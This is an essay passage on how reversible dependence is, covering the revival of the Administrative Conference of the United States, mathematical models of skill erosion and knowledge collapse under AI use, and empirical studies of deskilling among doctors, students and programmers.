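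The Administrative Conference of the United States ran out of funding and stopped work on 31 October 1995 (Pritzker, 2015, *Administrative Conference of the United States Historical Supplement*). Drawing on her experience on the staff of the House Judiciary Committee, Jensen (2015) reports in *An Informal Legislative History of the Reauthorization of the Administrative Conference* that the conference dismissed its employees and hurriedly gave away its archives, and that a new commission on bankruptcy law got some of its computers. She adds that members of Congress kept introducing bills that assigned the conference new duties for more than ten years, although nobody was there to carry them out.

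Chris Cannon, a Republican from Utah, took up the cause of the Administrative Conference of the United States in 2003, when he became chairman of the House subcommittee responsible for it. He wanted support from both parties, so his staff approached two Supreme Court justices who seldom agreed. Antonin Scalia had chaired the conference in the 1970s, and Stephen Breyer had taken part in its work for more than a decade. Both testified in its favour in May 2004, and by October Congress had renewed its authorisation.

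The legal step took a few months, but the rest took more than five years. Congress provided no money until March 2009, when it appropriated $1.5 million. The conference still could not spend anything without a chairman, and the Senate did not confirm one until March 2010.

The new chairman was Paul Verkuil, a law professor who had done research for the old conference. In *Statement of Paul R. Verkuil* (2010), he told Congress that he was working in rooms borrowed from another agency, had email but no website yet, and was still hiring. He also arranged for the government to republish the 200 old recommendations. The conference is still active. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Adopts Four New Recommendations at 84th Plenary Session* (2026) reports on a recent meeting.

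The conference recovered its statute, methods, published advice and some of the people who had known it before, but not its old staff as a group or the studies it would have made during a gap of more than fourteen years. David Vladeck, another law professor, said at a 2009 briefing that its absence had been devastating for the development of administrative law. Vladeck supported the conference and may have exaggerated, but if agencies adopted worse procedures in those years, it is too late to advise them on those decisions.

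### Why only one of them came back

ACUS was easier to restart because most of its expertise belonged to its members, who kept their ordinary jobs when it closed. They still met through the American Bar Association, which also kept the conference's handbook of administrative law in print. Verkuil could therefore invite people who already knew each other. The OTA had also used many outside experts, but its studies were run by full-time analysts who had to find work elsewhere when it closed.

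ACUS and the OTA also differed in their enemies and rivals. Few people outside the law had heard of ACUS, and Breyer testified that he knew of no other institution ready to do the same job. The OTA had angered conservatives over missile defence, and its opponents could point to the GAO as a substitute, though only a partial one. After 1995 the OTA's support came mostly from Democrats, while ACUS had a Republican champion when Republicans controlled Congress.

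The revival of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) shows that the loss of an institution is not always permanent. It is weak evidence of how often institutions can return, because ACUS was small, cheap and well liked, and reviving it still took a great deal of persistence. Vladeck calls its resurrection "improbable" in *The Administrative Conference at Fifty*.

Delay also made the closures harder to reverse. An employee who was 40 when the two offices closed was 55 when ACUS reopened, and could still have trained a successor. That person is now 71. If Congress had changed its mind about the OTA in early 1996, it could probably have rehired many of the analysts and let them finish their studies. Today it would have to hire an almost entirely new staff, and few members of Congress remember using the office.

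Waiting can sometimes make it easier to restore an abandoned technology or institution. The politicians who closed it eventually leave office, and a danger that seemed remote may become familiar, as GPS jamming did for South Korea. Newer equipment may also do the job better. But these changes help little if the people and sites are gone by then.

Even then, a legislature can start again. Congress created the OTA in 1972 without any former staff to call on. But the office needed years to earn a reputation. In 1979 the senator in charge of its budget was still passing on complaints that its studies were mediocre and ended up in a warehouse. By 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was praising its quality controls, even while accusing it of bias over missile defence. If a new office took as long, Congress could restore the OTA's function in about a decade, which would be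 a costly reversal for a Congress that could wait that long.

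## Models of whether people could stop relying on AI

No society has relied on AI long enough to show whether it could stop, so researchers have studied the question with mathematical models. Three models from 2026 produce different results, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what happens when people try to regain a lost skill.

### Adopting AI and going back

In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) models a large group of people who all do the same kind of task, either alone or with AI. Each person has a skill level s, between 0 and 1, that measures the quality of the work they can do without help.

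| Way of working | Payoff | How skill changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | s | ds/dt = λH(1 − s) |
| With AI | b − cx | ds/dt = −λA × s |

Here b is the benefit of AI and x is the fraction of people who use it. The term cx is the value AI-assisted work loses when many people produce similar results with the same tools. Lambiotte first leaves this term out, so AI-assisted work is worth b to everyone, regardless of skill. Practice moves a person's skill towards 1 at the relearning rate λH, and reliance on AI moves it towards 0 at the erosion rate λA.

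About once per period, each person compares earnings with someone chosen at random and may copy that person's way of working. The chance of copying is about one half, and somewhat higher if the other person earns more. Because people compare only current earnings, an AI user who copies a skilled colleague's way of working may be disappointed, since copying it does not give them the colleague's skill.

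In a group of experts, each expert earns 1 and the first AI user earns b. AI therefore spreads only if b is greater than 1, that is, if AI does better work than an expert.

Suppose that everyone uses AI and has lost the skill, and one person, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, stops using it. The holdout earns almost nothing at first but improves with practice, and may return to AI at any time. Independent work spreads if each holdout wins over more than one AI user, on average, before returning to AI. Lambiotte shows that this happens only if the holdout's average skill during the attempt is greater than b.

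That average is easy to calculate if payoffs have very little influence on whom people copy, a case called weak selection. It then depends only on ρ, the average length of an attempt divided by the time that relearning takes. The benefit of AI must fall below

θ* = ρ / (1 + ρ)

before the group goes back. In Lambiotte's default case an attempt lasts two periods on average, and relearning takes about five, by which time a holdout has regained 63 percent of full skill. So ρ is 0.4, and θ* is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29.

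| Benefit of AI (b) | Group of experts | Group that has lost the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Adopts AI | Keeps using AI |
| 0.6 | Keeps working alone | Keeps using AI |
| 0.2 | Keeps working alone | Goes back to working alone |

Because of this hysteresis, experts who adopted AI when the benefit rose from 0.6 to 1.2 may not go back to working without it when the benefit returns to 0.6. When payoffs influence copying more strongly, the threshold for going back is 0.32 instead of 0.29, and Lambiotte's simulations of 10,000 people agree with that figure.

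Doubling the speed at which people relearn the skill raises this threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, so training for people who want to stop relying on AI would make a return easier. The speed at which people lose the skill does not affect the threshold, because a holdout starts with no skill however quickly it disappeared.

Erosion matters when the advantage of AI is temporary. Lambiotte simulated a group of experts for whom the benefit of AI rose from 0.6 to 1.2, as it might if a supplier cut its prices for a while, and then fell back. After 15 periods at the higher level, the group always returned to working without AI. After 16 periods it stayed with AI in 30 percent of the runs, and after 17 it always stayed. If people reconsider their choice once a week, 16 periods is about four months. Halving the speed of erosion raises this threshold to about 21 periods, and doubling the speed lowers it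 to 13.

In these runs, people also chose at random between the two ways of working 2 percent of the time, because otherwise the experts would have had no AI user to copy. These random choices make both states less stable. The group adopts AI when the benefit reaches about 0.82 and goes back when it falls to about 0.48.

The outcome also depends on who still has the skill. Lambiotte simulated several groups that each started with 70 percent of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. Some ended with everyone using AI and others with nobody using it. In the default case, the skill of people who still work without AI has about three times as much influence on a return to working without it as the skill of AI users, which is fading.

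### Why holdouts give up

In Lambiotte's model, no AI user loses anything permanently. Suppose b is 0.6 and someone with no skill stops using AI. By the relearning equation, that person earns more than 0.6 after less than five periods, and after about eleven has made up for the low earnings at the start. From then on, they earn up to 0.4 more in every period than they would with AI. Unlike the ten hospitals that shared a file format, they don't need anyone else to switch. People stay dependent because the average person who stops using AI goes back to it after two periods.

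In this model, leaving AI is a costly reversal, though the loss is fairly small. Reliance becomes practically irreversible because nobody in the model plans a few months ahead. Lambiotte lists forward-looking decisions as a possible extension and has not calibrated the model against data.

Many real skills take far longer than five weeks to learn. If a skill took five years and people still gave up after two weeks, ρ would be about 0.008, and AI would have to become almost worthless before anyone stopped relying on it. Medical schools deal with this problem by making students commit to years of training before they can earn a doctor's salary. A society that wanted to recover a difficult skill would probably need a similar arrangement.

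Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, found hysteresis in a closely related model. In their main example, adoption jumps when the benefit of AI rises to 0.925 and drops only when the benefit falls to 0.325. They also show that skill loss alone is not enough to cause this. If the penalty for similar output is stronger than the effect of skill loss, the population settles on a mixture of AI users and people who work alone, and the mixture changes smoothly with the benefit. AI systems with more varied output could therefore make widespread adoption harder to reverse.

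Krakauer (2026) makes a stronger claim about permanence in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, which models a single user. In the model, competence collapses when a tool is available more than about 38% of the time to someone who never learned the skill, or 87% to someone well trained. Krakauer also assumes that practice can restore only as much competence as the tool lets its user work out. A map shows how places relate to one another, but satellite navigation hides its calculations, so its users have nothing to rebuild their skill from. A driver can still switch to a map, which in Krakauer's terms has a higher ceiling on the competence that practice can restore. The loss is permanent only if all such tools are gone, along with everyone who could teach the skill without one.

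### Park, Kim and Han's threshold

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make relearning harder. They describe human capability, H, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D, both between 0 and 1. Capability changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

In the first equation, people learn at a rate set by α and forget at a rate set by β. They learn only from the share of tasks they still do, 1 − D, and improve more slowly as they approach mastery. Learning also builds on existing capability, so people with little capability learn slowly. The small number ε, usually 0.01, represents what education could do for someone who starts with no capability. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is more capable than they are and when others delegate too.

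Beginners in Lambiotte's model progress fastest at the start, while those in Park and colleagues' model make almost no progress at first. Most of Park and colleagues' warnings about permanent loss result from this difference.

They simulated 100 people for 200 steps with AI of different capabilities, K, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

| AI capability (K) | Human capability at the end |
|---|---|
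| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

In Park and colleagues' model, human capability falls most steeply when K is about 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. By their measure, which compares scores on professional tests, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. They acknowledge that test scores may overstate what AI can do at work, and that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model.

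The figure of 0.85 depends on where the simulations start. People begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks, so AI at 0.85 is better than they are. When Park and colleagues solve the equations from a capability of 0.95 with almost no delegation, people keep nearly all their capability for every AI capability K below 1. The skilled state disappears from the equations only when AI matches the best humans. The outcome therefore depends as much on how skilled people are when AI arrives as on how capable the AI is, which agrees with Krakauer's result.

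### How much practice is enough

Park and colleagues also tested a rule requiring people to do some of their tasks without AI. With K at 0.9, capability ended at 0.159 without the rule and at 0.305 when people did 20 percent of their tasks themselves, or about one working day a week. This was a 92 percent increase, but still less than a third of full capability. Only the strictest rule they tested, 40 percent, kept capability above 0.5, their threshold for resilience. Breakdowns also raised capability, from 0.127 with perfectly reliable AI to 0.346 with AI that failed a quarter of the time.

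The benefit of practicing one day a week depends heavily on how many tasks AI can do. The simulations assume about 70 percent, so people who practice a fifth of the time still delegate 56 percent of all tasks. With the usual rates, α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, capability then settles at about 0.26, close to the reported 0.305. If AI could do 90 percent of tasks, people following the same rule would delegate 72 percent, and capability would settle at about 0.02. A practice rule that works for today's AI could therefore fail as AI takes over more kinds of work, even if everyone followed it.

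### Would recovery take centuries?

Park and colleagues write that after ten years of delegation, a society would need to practise without AI for centuries to get its capability back. They estimate this time as roughly 1/(αε), which is 100/α, or 2,000 time units when α is 0.05. Their supplement gives this as the time to get from zero capability to one half after people stop using AI.

Their own equation gives a much shorter time. If people delegate nothing, D is zero and the forgetting term disappears:

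dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

Integrating this from H = 0 to H = 0.5 gives

T = ln[(0.5 + ε) / (0.5 × ε)] / [α(1 + ε)]

With ε at 0.01, the logarithm is ln 102, or 4.62, so T is about 4.6/α, which is 92 time units instead of 2,000. People learn faster as they regain capability, and their speed has almost doubled by the time capability reaches 0.01. The larger figure is based on the very slow initial rate lasting throughout.

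The main text of *The enrichment paradox* supports the shorter time. Its analysis of how recovery depends on ε gives recovery times of 77.8 time units when ε is 0.01 and 28.0 when it is 0.25. Starting the integral from a capability of 0.01 instead of zero gives almost the same times, 77.7 and 27.9.

The claim that recovery would take centuries fails under the paper's usual rates. Full delegation takes about 154 time units to reduce capability from 1 to 0.01. If those 154 units are a decade, people who then stopped using AI would regain half of full capability in about five years and 99 percent in about eleven. Park and colleagues also fitted slower rates to school mathematics scores. If those are yearly rates, capability would take about 350 years to rise from zero to one half, but a decade of full delegation would reduce it by only about 4 percent.

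Making ε a hundred times smaller only doubles the recovery time, to about 9.2/α. Zero capability is an absorbing state only if ε is exactly zero, which would mean that no teacher, book or experiment could help a beginner.

The trap in this model comes from continued delegation. When D is 1, nobody practises, and capability stays at zero whatever the value of ε. A government could break the trap by banning AI for the task, but once it lifted the ban, delegation would start growing again unless people had become more capable than the AI. With K at 0.9, reaching that level from zero would take about 135 time units. If AI is at least as good as the best humans, no amount of practice is enough. People could still regain the skill in finite time, but they would keep it only as long as the ban lasted.

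### Knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) is about the knowledge a community shares. A doctor needs general knowledge of medicine as well as facts about the patient. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. The doctor's reward comes almost entirely from helping the patient, while the benefit to the profession goes to others. If AI gives accurate advice about each patient, doctors have less reason to make the effort, and the profession learns less.

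In a simplified notation, the stock of general knowledge, X, changes from one generation to the next by

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + g(t)) + d

where g(t) is what people's learning adds and d measures how much the world changes, for example because new diseases appear. Suppose d is 0.1 and the stock is 5. If learning adds 5, the stock rises to 10, and change in the world then brings it back to 5, since 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. If learning adds less than 5, the next generation inherits a smaller stock.

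A smaller stock also makes learning less worthwhile, because facts about a patient are of little use to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease. Whether this leads to collapse depends on how much people cut their effort in response. When the stock is already small, a further fall of 1 percent reduces the reward for effort by about half a percent and the effort needed to maintain the stock by about 2 percent. If people cut their effort by more than that, the stock keeps shrinking. This happens when the elasticity of effort, the percentage fall in effort caused by a 1 percent fall in the reward, is greater than 4.

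With a lower elasticity, AI reduces the stock of knowledge but cannot destroy it, and if AI disappeared the stock would recover from any level above zero. With a higher elasticity, a community ends with a large stock of knowledge only if it starts above a tipping point. Below that point, the stock drifts towards zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Beyond a certain accuracy, every community ends in what Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse, in which AI still gives each person excellent advice but nobody knows enough to benefit from it.

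### A moratorium and its limits

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a two-stage policy for a community at risk of collapse. A regulator first suppresses AI advice completely, so people have to learn for themselves and the stock of general knowledge grows. Once the stock is safely above the tipping point, the regulator allows AI again but permanently limits its accuracy by adding random errors to its advice. A community that still has plenty of general knowledge can skip the first stage.

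In the model, general knowledge cannot recover from a stock of exactly zero, even if AI disappears. Without general knowledge, nobody gains from studying a particular case, and one person's effort is too small to create any. But the stock never reaches zero in a finite time, so the important limit is the tipping point that would exist without any AI. The moratorium works only if the stock is still above that point. Below it, knowledge keeps declining during the moratorium because too little is left to make learning worthwhile.

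For a regulator who can only change the quality of AI advice, a loss beyond that point is truly irreversible. Real governments have other options, such as paying people to learn or do research. Acemoglu and colleagues don't include such payments, but a wage for learning would produce some effort even with no stock of knowledge, so knowledge would no longer be stuck at zero.

They also judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future. By that standard, welfare lost during a moratorium of any finite length, even two hundred years, doesn't count. The model can therefore show that a return is possible, but not whether people would think it worth that loss. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider the remedy politically infeasible.

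Kallel and El Louadi's most important criticism is that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends, and that it probably differs between fields. An elasticity above 4 is very high. Economists usually estimate the elasticity of working hours with respect to pay at below 1, although people may cut back more on learning when AI gives them the answer. The MIT Stone Center, which published the working paper, notes in its summary that learning is "sticky" in professions with mandatory training. In those fields, AI would erode shared knowledge without eliminating it.

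People might also use the time that AI saves to learn something else, a possibility that Kallel and El Louadi say the model omits. Park and colleagues tested this in a version of their model with two skills. People who spent the saved time on the second skill ended with slightly more total capability if AI could do only the first, but they lost both skills if AI could do both.

AI may also add to general knowledge. In mathematics, for example, it can produce new results that a computer checks. In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues find that any steady supply of such knowledge replaces the zero state with a low but positive one.

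### Older experts and new generations

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the writer Hollis Robbins raises the related objection that everyone in the model belongs to the same generation, works for a single period and learns for the same reason. Real communities include older experts who teach others and correct mistakes. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who help keep children alive after their own childbearing years in every human population that anthropologists have studied. AI doesn't weaken the experts' motive, because they aren't working for the private benefit that AI replaces. Their contribution would work like the supply of AI-generated knowledge in the extension, so zero would no longer be a steady state.

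Robbins is right about the mathematics, and even a small group could preserve a surprising amount. A small stock is easier to maintain because there is less to go out of date. In the example above, learning that adds 5 keeps the stock at 5. If everyone else stopped learning and older experts added only 0.5, a tenth as much, the stock would settle at 2, or 40 percent of its former level. If they added 0.05, it would settle at about 0.7, or 14 percent.

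But older experts learned their skills when they were young. If AI removes beginners' reason to learn, eventually nobody will be able to take over from them. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by the economist Enrique Ide on a similar danger, in which firms automate entry-level tasks and novices no longer pick up tacit knowledge from experienced colleagues. Robbins's experts would therefore protect knowledge for only a few decades unless somebody recruited and trained their successors. Robbins proposes permanent jobs in medicine, law, engineering and education for senior people who check and correct AI's work. These jobs would help most if each expert also had apprentices.

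### What the models leave out

None of the three models includes an archive. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that old knowledge loses value because the world changes. This is reasonable for financial markets and new diseases, but less so for anatomy or mathematics, where a good textbook can remain useful for a century.

Park and colleagues' model represents schools only through ε, which stays the same however long people have depended on AI. Park and colleagues recommend keeping ε above about 0.10 through training, documentation and apprenticeships. At 0.10, capability would rise from zero to half its full level in about 2.3/α, half the time it would take if ε were 0.01. In practice, ε would probably fall as teachers retired and schools dropped the subject, so a society that waited longer to stop relying on AI would recover more slowly.

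The models also have no separate group that never adopts AI. In Lambiotte's model, anyone may copy anyone else, so the few people who work without AI are always surrounded by AI users. Acemoglu and colleagues divide their population into islands, but every island has the same AI and none learns from another. *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (Solé and colleagues, 2026) treats AI use as an infection that spreads between people, which suggests that a separate group might avoid it. A country or profession that kept working without AI could supply teachers to the rest, much as the US Merchant Marine Academy kept teaching celestial navigation after the Navy had stopped.

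These omissions make the models too pessimistic, but other omissions make them too optimistic. In Lambiotte's model, a person can regain full skill through practice alone, even if everyone else uses AI. But someone learning to read scans needs a teacher, or at least a way to find out later which patients were ill. The hospital also needs to have kept the jobs and the equipment.

Relearning also means doing the work badly for a while. Lambiotte's holdouts simply earn less during that time, but a hospital could not let beginners diagnose patients alone. It would have to pay for supervised training alongside its normal service, and it would probably still need AI to provide that service.

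## Measured effects of AI use on skills and training

Researchers can find out whether people have lost a skill by testing them without AI. To find out whether the skill comes back, they have to keep testing people as they practise. Many researchers have tested people just after taking the AI away, but hardly any have followed them long enough to see whether the skill returns.

A poor score without AI can also have different causes. The person may have lost the skill, never acquired it, or still have it but be making less effort. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, distinguishes the first, deskilling, from the second, "never-skilling". Doctors who never acquired a skill need the full training because, unlike deskilled doctors, they have nothing to rebuild from.

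### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors judge each other's work by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked without it on some days. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations done without AI. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas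 in about 39 more patients. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The doctors may therefore have been seeing different patients, or working faster. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex but had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

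The results with AI add to the doubt, because the doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, still below their earlier rate without AI. If deskilling explains this, the doctors lost more ability in three months than the AI could make up for. A change in patients or workload seems a simpler explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because their doctors had become worse at working without it.

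The Polish centres were still using AI when their study ended, so it has no data on recovery. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that did take the AI away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases between 2021 and 2025. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

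| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' drop might be temporary, lasting only while they used AI on other days.

The trial is the best evidence so far that colonoscopy skills survive a period with AI, but it does not rule out a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The margin of error for this group also includes a fall in detection rate from 28 percent to about 23 percent. Several of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14. By then they had been in the study for about two years on average, and ordinary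 practice may have improved their work enough to hide a loss.

A longer study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline. They followed doctors at a single centre for three years, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Detection without AI held steady among the weaker doctors and improved among those who had started with high rates. The research team included developers of the AI system, so an independent study would be useful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

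### What students and programmers failed to learn

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment at a high school in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with a chatbot that would answer any question, others used an AI tutor that offered guidance instead of solutions, and a third group practised without AI. The experiment consisted of four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

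Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports that the students' practice scores were 48 percent higher with the unrestricted chatbot and 127 percent higher with the tutor than without AI. On a later exam taken without help, those who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17 percent worse than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the group without it.

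The students were still learning the material, so the 17 percent gap measures never-skilling, or failure to acquire a skill in the first place. They had missed part of a lesson, which a teacher could presumably teach again. The exam came at the end of the same session, so the result doesn't show how large the gap would have been a month later or how much extra teaching would have closed it.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested 1,222 American adults, recruited online, on skills most of them already had. In three randomised experiments, they gave some participants an AI assistant, GPT-5, for the first part of a set of problems. They then removed it without warning and compared how many of the last three problems each group solved.

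| Task | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the difference, because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and AI helped some weak participants pass that check. The second experiment screened people with a test taken without AI, and the gap shrank to 6 percentage points. In that experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested from the start.

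These adults had used AI for only ten or fifteen minutes, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions. They had practised less during the session and may also have been less willing to try. In the first and third experiments, people who had lost the AI skipped significantly more problems, and nobody's pay depended on correct answers. Liu and colleagues warn that such effects could become difficult to reverse if they build up over years of use. Their experiments can't test this, because the researchers tested everyone immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

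The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern. Making help cheaper led people to ask for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. Few studies test people after a longer delay. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for their coursework showed a lasting disadvantage. This suggests that the gap doesn't close by itself, but it doesn't show how much study would close it.

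Professionals learning something new had the same difficulty. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) reports that the developers with AI averaged 50 percent on a quiz straight afterwards, while the others averaged 67 percent. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

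The four developers who had the AI write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 percent on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent, nearly as much as those without AI. Shen and Tamkin think mistakes explain much of the difference between developers with and without AI. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out how to fix them, while the typical AI user ran into one. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check what an AI has written.

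The session lasted about an hour, and Shen and Tamkin did not test the developers again. An experienced programmer who had learned little about Trio could probably catch up with a few hours of work. It would be more worrying if programmers learned this little about every new tool over the first five years of their careers.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble stopping people from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. A school or employer that required regular practice without AI would face the same problem, especially with people working at home.

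### Evidence over months and years

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Skill grew more slowly among users whose practice records suggested that AI was doing the work for them. The exception was users who had been on the rosters for two major programming contests that prohibit AI. The contests may select people who use AI to learn more, and the prospect of competing without it may also give them a reason to use it that way. The data can't rule out that some users turned to AI because they had stopped improving, and slower growth doesn't mean that their skill declined.

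Studies of a few weeks or months have mostly lacked a comparison group. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Rani and colleagues in which people became less accurate on new questions over several weeks of AI use. The study had no group that never used AI, so the decline could have been caused by either AI use or boredom. A 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues found that AI helped while it was available and detected no loss of skill afterwards. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), by Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, reports that daily AI use among participants at a German campus rose from 52 to 96 percent in about six months. The researchers surveyed between 21 and 36 people at a time and consider six months too short to show whether any change in skill would reverse.

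Some workers have kept what they learned with AI. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents at a firm where AI suggested replies during live conversations. The agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and newer and weaker agents gained the most. When the system broke down, agents who had been using it kept part of their improvement. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the best ones.

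Tsipursky offers a plausible reason why the results differed from those at the Turkish school. An agent who edits a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and then handles another case, while a student who copies a solution gets no such feedback. The evidence from the breakdowns is only suggestive, and it does not show that AI leaves older skills intact, since the newest agents had few skills to lose. But it does mean that AI might help people relearn a task as well as cause them to forget it.

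### Sudden withdrawals

In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority halted ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns, creating an early natural experiment. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the ban affected software developers' output. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) adds that the ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although developers closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests).

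Some developers had never used ChatGPT, and others got around the ban with software that hid their location. ChatGPT had also been available for only four months, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. The ban shows that developers could give up AI with little loss at the start, but a ban today would interrupt habits that many of them have had for years.

Lenharo describes a 2018 case study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is better evidence of deskilling than any of the one-hour experiments, because the accountants had once known how to do the work. But the study covers only one group, so it is a poor guide to how long relearning would take elsewhere.

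In February 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using products from the AI company Anthropic, with up to six months to phase them out in some cases. Anthropic challenged the order in court. An agency that obeyed could replace Anthropic's model with a competitor's, so the order tested lock-in to one supplier and gave little information about whether officials could work without AI.

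### The supply of new experts

A profession needs beginners to replace the experts who retire. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use at work mostly show people applying skills they already have. Controlled experiments can show whether beginners are learning, but only on a small scale, so researchers have to look for indirect signs, such as how many beginners find jobs.

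Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, though total employment had not clearly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Head Topics's *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reported that young people there were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak economy or some other general cause.

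These figures measure how many people get the chance to learn at work, not how skilled they are. Employers can start hiring again whenever they like, but how long they wait matters more. For example, a hypothetical profession that takes on 1,000 beginners a year, each of whom works for 40 years, has 40,000 members. If it hires a fifth fewer beginners for five years, it will be 1,000 people short, or 2.5 percent. If it hires none for five years, it will be 12.5 percent short, but 35,000 people will remain who could train the next group. Half of the profession would be gone only after 20 years without recruits. This assumes that the remaining members keep doing the work themselves. If they hand it to AI, the profession could run out of teachers much sooner.

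University enrolment affects the supply of graduates a few years later. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports National Student Clearinghouse data showing that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at American colleges fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026. Over two years, undergraduate programmes have lost 18 percent of their students and graduate programmes 27 percent.

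American computing departments have recovered from a worse fall in enrollment. After the dot-com crash of 2000, the number of new computer science majors at research universities dropped by about half in five years, but later rose well above its old peak. The departments had stayed open and kept their professors, so they could expand when students returned. Even so, recovery takes time. Students put off in 2026 would have graduated in about 2030, and if demand for programmers recovers in 2028, the students it attracts will not graduate until 2032. Losing graduate students could slow a recovery further, since universities recruit their teachers from among them. But a student who avoids computing may study something equally useful, in which case society loses nothing overall.

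### Questions that people no longer ask in public

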